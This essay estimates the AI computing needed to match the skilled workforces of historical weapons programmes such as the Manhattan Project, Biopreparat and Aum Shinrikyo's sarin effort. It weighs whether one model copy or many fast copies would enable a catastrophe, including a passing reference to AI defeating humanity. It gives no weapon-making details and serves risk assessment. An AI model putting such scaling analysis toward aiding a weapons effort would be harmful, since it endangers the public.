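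That comes to $750 of computing an hour for each worker replaced. At Milkweed's price of about $12 an hour for an H100, replacing one worker would take about 60 chips. The tenfold cost is an assumption, and Epoch AI's figures show AI costing less than people for work that models could already do. An hour of debugging cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a software engineer. But the comment is about the moment when AI first reaches expert level, and new abilities can be very expensive. Its author expected this scarcity to last three months or less.

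Even for one model, k can vary with the kind of work. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that the world's compute can support 6.8 million digital employees, whose output of code and documents could match that of 68 to 680 million people. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a world total for January 2026. If 01.me assumed a similar number of chips, each chip would support about half a digital employee and could do the writing and programming of 4.5 to 45 people. However, 01.me finds that agents using ordinary desktop software are no faster than people and take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

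| Source | Basis | Workers per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | Forecast of thinking speed in late 2027 | about 150 |
| *Counting AGIs* | Davidson's copies of GPT-4, at 5 to 30 per cent of theoretical speed | 15 to 90 |
| Epoch AI | Thinking speed and software tasks combined | 15 (0.8 to 625) |
| 01.me | Code and documents, on 15 million chips | 4.5 to 45 |
| Milkweed | Price of completed software tasks | 6 |
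| Epoch AI | Brain comparison, adjusted to eight-hour days | 0.7 |
| *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* | Expert-level AI at ten times human cost | about 1/60 |

We calculated all the figures per chip from the sources' inputs. The estimates based on present-day work are mostly between about 5 and 50, and the very low figure is for expert-level AI when it is new. A weapons programme would need both routine work and expert judgement, so no single k is right for the whole programme. Longer tasks do not seem to be disproportionately expensive. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that among tasks AI completed successfully, its cost relative to a person's did not rise with task length.

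### Why agents are not worker-equivalents

Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate is much larger, but it counts agents instead of workers. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session of a model. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits AI chip production, to estimate how many Nvidia GB300 chips manufacturers could make from 2025 to 2027. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip could run at once. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the result is 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models.

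If they ran nonstop, these agents would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40. But hours worked don't measure how much the agents would produce, since Li and Bye note that agents can be much faster than people but the quality of their work varies.

The number of agents also depends on the model. Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model. That is at least 11 times as many as with frontier models, but total useful work might rise much less, or even fall if DeepSeek V4 Pro could not do the hardest tasks.

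Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI systems, directly measures how many agents a chip can run. It replays recorded sessions of coding agents and finds the largest number of agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Vaughan (2026), in *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck*, reports results of 57.5 agents per chip for a rack of GB300s and 1.4 for the older H200.

The H200's result suggests that 15 workers per chip may be too high for agents on older hardware. Epoch AI's 2025 figures imply that each H100-equivalent produced about 460 tokens a second, enough for 13 copies at 35 tokens a second. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, yet it ran only 1.4 agents. Each agent has to keep a long record of its work in the chip's memory, which leaves less room for others, and the models compared may also have differed in size.

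A copy running at 35 tokens a second finishes as many software tasks as 0.4 to 4 workers. If that were true of the agents in the benchmark, an H200 would support the equivalent of about 0.6 to 6 workers and a GB300 about 23 to 230. These figures are rough, but they show that a chip count means little unless we know the type of chip.

Counting in H100-equivalents does not solve this problem, because the unit usually measures calculating speed, while agents also depend on memory and on connections between chips. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit calculation, a common measure of speed, grew 2.6-fold. The average number of agents that could run per unit of calculating speed therefore rose about 1.8-fold, even without better models.

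A Russian-language article on the same research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that one GB300 should have eight times the capacity of an H200 for running agents. At that ratio, 75 GB300s could do the work of 600 H200s. But when Epoch AI checked its calculation against a real model, the GB300 achieved only about half the expected throughput.

### Converting the headcounts

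The simplest conversion assumes AI could replace everyone on the payroll. This is unrealistic for bricklayers and laboratory technicians, but it shows how many chips would match each headcount if all the work could be done from a computer. The table uses the central estimate of 15 workers per chip, both ends of Epoch AI's interval, and the case in which each worker needs 60 chips.

| Who counts | People | Chips at 1/60 worker each | At 0.8 | At 15 | At 625 |
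|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, everyone at the peak | 125,000 | 7.5 million | 156,000 | 8,300 | 200 |
| Manhattan Project, skilled staff (assumed share) | 17,000 | 1 million | 21,000 | 1,100 | 27 |
| Los Alamos | 2,000 to 4,000 | 120,000 to 240,000 | 2,500 to 5,000 | 130 to 270 | 3 to 6 |
| Biopreparat, all employees | 32,000 | 1.9 million | 40,000 | 2,100 | 51 |
| Biopreparat, scientists and engineers | 9,000 | 540,000 | 11,000 | 600 | 14 |
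| Aum, sarin factory | 100 | 6,000 | 125 | 7 | under 1 |
| Aum, laboratory team | 5 | 300 | 6 | under 1 | under 1 |

A leading AI company would have enough hardware for any of these workforces if each chip could run at least 0.8 workers. At 0.8 workers per chip, the largest workforce would need 156,000 chips, a third of what Epoch AI estimated OpenAI had for running its models in 2025. But if each expert-level worker needed 60 chips, Biopreparat's scientists and engineers alone would need more chips than OpenAI had for running its models, and the whole Manhattan Project would need half of the world's total for January 2026.

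For smaller groups, cost may matter more than the number of chips in the world. At $12 an hour each, 600 chips would cost about $63 million a year and 8,300 chips about $870 million. Epoch AI's figures for debugging suggest a similar cost for the smaller workforce. If AI could do an hour of anyone's work for $1 to $10, replacing 9,000 people who worked 2,000 hours a year would cost $18 million to $180 million. A government could easily afford that, and Aum, with assets of about $1 billion, might have been able to afford it too.

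A group might not have to rent whole chips. It could pay by the token to use a model from a company that serves many customers on the same hardware. The "under 1" in the table means that a team of five would use a small part of such a system.

The estimates change when we count only the work that AI could do. None of the programmes left records of s, the share of work that can be done on a computer, so in the next table we assume 30 per cent for the Manhattan Project and Biopreparat, and 10 per cent for Aum's laboratory team, whose chemist spent most of his time at the bench. We also assume that half of the AI effort is wasted through duplication and poor coordination, so d equals 2. We chose these values only to show how the formula works.

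| Programme | Skilled person-years and duration | AI workers at the programme's own pace | Chips at k = 15 | Chips to finish in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, skilled staff | 25,000 over 3 years | 5,000 | 330 | 1,000 |
| Los Alamos, including support staff | 2,500 to 5,000 over 2.5 years | 600 to 1,200 | 40 to 80 | 100 to 200 |
| Biopreparat, weapons work | 40,000 to 80,000 over 18 years | 1,300 to 2,700 | 90 to 180 | 1,600 to 3,200 |
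| Aum, laboratory team | 7 over 1.5 years | 1 | under 1 | under 1 |

At its historical pace, Biopreparat would need fewer chips than the Manhattan Project because its work was spread over 18 years. It would need more to finish in one year because its total labour was larger. The last column is probably unrealistic, since no amount of AI labour could have built the plants or completed the experiments in that time.

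Doubling s or eliminating the wasted effort would change the number of chips by only a factor of two. The skilled total for the Manhattan Project could be from 10,000 to 50,000 person-years, depending on how many of its operating and research staff were skilled. But k varies by a factor of about 750 within Epoch AI's interval, more than all the other terms combined. Better staffing records would therefore do little to narrow the range of chip counts.

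The people AI could not replace would probably be harder to find than the chips. On the same assumptions, the Manhattan Project would still need about 5,800 skilled people for three years, as well as its builders and plant operators. Aum's team would need more than six person-years of laboratory work.

### What falling costs would do

AI is becoming cheaper so quickly that any chip count may soon be out of date. In a September 2026 report, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. If the number of chips needed fell as fast, Biopreparat's 600 would become 46 after one year and fewer than 4 after two.

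Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article about the report, explains how Emberson and Roodman measured the decline. For each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, they looked for the cheapest model that could achieve it at a given time, including the cost of all the tokens it used. An OpenAI model released in the first half of 2025 correctly answered 81 per cent of one set of advanced science questions for about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

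Other estimates suggest a slower fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year. Emberson and Roodman also found that the decline slowed from 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reached a new level to 32 per cent a quarter (nearly fivefold a year) two years later.

| Yearly fall in chips needed | At the start | After one year | After two years |
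|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 600 | 46 | under 4 |
| 10-fold | 600 | 60 | 6 |
| 5-fold | 600 | 120 | 24 |

The estimate of 15 workers per chip dates from October 2025, so the first year of this decline may already have happened. Work that GPT-5 could do then might now need only a small fraction of the chips. But the decline would not reduce the chips needed for work that GPT-5 could never do, and a weapons project might depend on that work.

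The number of chips needed may not fall as fast as the price. Some of the price decline may come from shrinking profit margins, since a company whose model reaches a new level first can charge more until competitors catch up. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that the price could then fall more than the cost of production does. Emberson and Roodman suggest this explanation but do not test it.

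Cheaper hardware can also lower the price without reducing the number of H100-equivalents. The comment on fewer, smarter AIs roughly estimates that the same computing power costs 1.5 times less each year. If so, better models and software would account for about a ninefold fall, and 600 chips would become 69 after a year, not 46. Shortages, on the other hand, could keep prices high even while each task needed fewer chips.

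Another reason for caution is that the tests consist of separate problems with definite answers, and developers may train models specifically to do well on them. A cheap model that matches a more expensive one on science questions may not match it on a month of engineering, where an agent has to remember earlier decisions and use other software. A project would also have to keep switching to the cheapest adequate model to get the full saving, and it would always need enough chips to hold the model in memory.

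The most capable systems have not become cheaper in the same way. Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks had depended on more expensive models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, accepts his point that models often solve harder tasks by using more computing power on each one, but argues that the burden may not last because the cost of any given ability falls quickly. Hardware may therefore limit a new ability most in the few months after it appears, and only the largest companies may be able to use it on a large scale during that time.

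### One copy or many

The case for worrying about a single copy of a model is that a small group mostly lacks expertise, not labour. Aum's five-person laboratory team killed people in two attacks, and about one AI worker-equivalent could have done its desk work. The much larger state programmes spent labour on mass production, rival approaches and research that is now public, all of which a group repeating known work could skip. The Nth Country physicists produced their paper design in three person-years. If a model can act as the specialist a group is missing, restricting access to large data centres would do little to reduce the danger.

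But this argument depends on the model's advice working for untrained people, and the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear evidence that it did. Aum's worst attack killed about a dozen people, and no known group of five has caused a catastrophe on the scale of a state weapon. The claim that one copy would be enough therefore rests on what better advice might achieve. A single copy might also be expensive at first. If each expert-level worker cost $750 an hour, a team of five would cost about $33 million a year, slightly more than Aum spent on its factory.

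Those who expect a catastrophe to require many fast AI copies can point out that the programmes whose weapons could devastate cities used thousands of skilled person-years. Much of that labour went into problems nobody had solved before. A group seeking a new weapon would also face unsolved problems, and would need to explore and check many ideas and abandon most of them. Copies that think 50 times faster than people, as in Dean's forecast, could also finish long chains of reasoning sooner, which adding human staff could not do. For the defeat of all humanity that Cold Takes discusses, even the Manhattan Project may be much too small a benchmark.

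Even on this view, a smaller company might be able to assemble the workforce. At 15 workers per chip, one year of AI work on the scale of Los Alamos would take 100 to 200 chips, which a fairly small company could rent. At 60 chips per worker, it would take 90,000 to 180,000. The need for large data centres is therefore a barrier only if each AI worker requires many chips, or if the task is much larger than any in the historical record. Physical work might also slow the project so much that extra copies of the AI would have little to do.

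The conversion itself is a good argument for doubting that headcounts can settle the question. Depending on k, 9,000 scientists and engineers become 14 chips or 540,000, even before accounting for the share of their work AI could do. The idea of a human equivalent is also misleading when a model is excellent at some tasks and poor at others. In the discussion below the comment on fewer, smarter AIs, the commenter defended the idea for systems at least as good as top experts at everything, because the count would then be a lower bound on what they could do, but today's models don't meet that condition.

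Even so, the conversion shows that, except at the very low k for newly expert-level AI, a leading company has enough hardware to match every headcount in the table, so a shortage of chips would not stop it. For a small group, the headcount matters much less than whether a model can replace a missing specialist, and how much computing power that takes. If it takes little, the group may need only one copy of the model, even if the programme it is imitating employed thousands.
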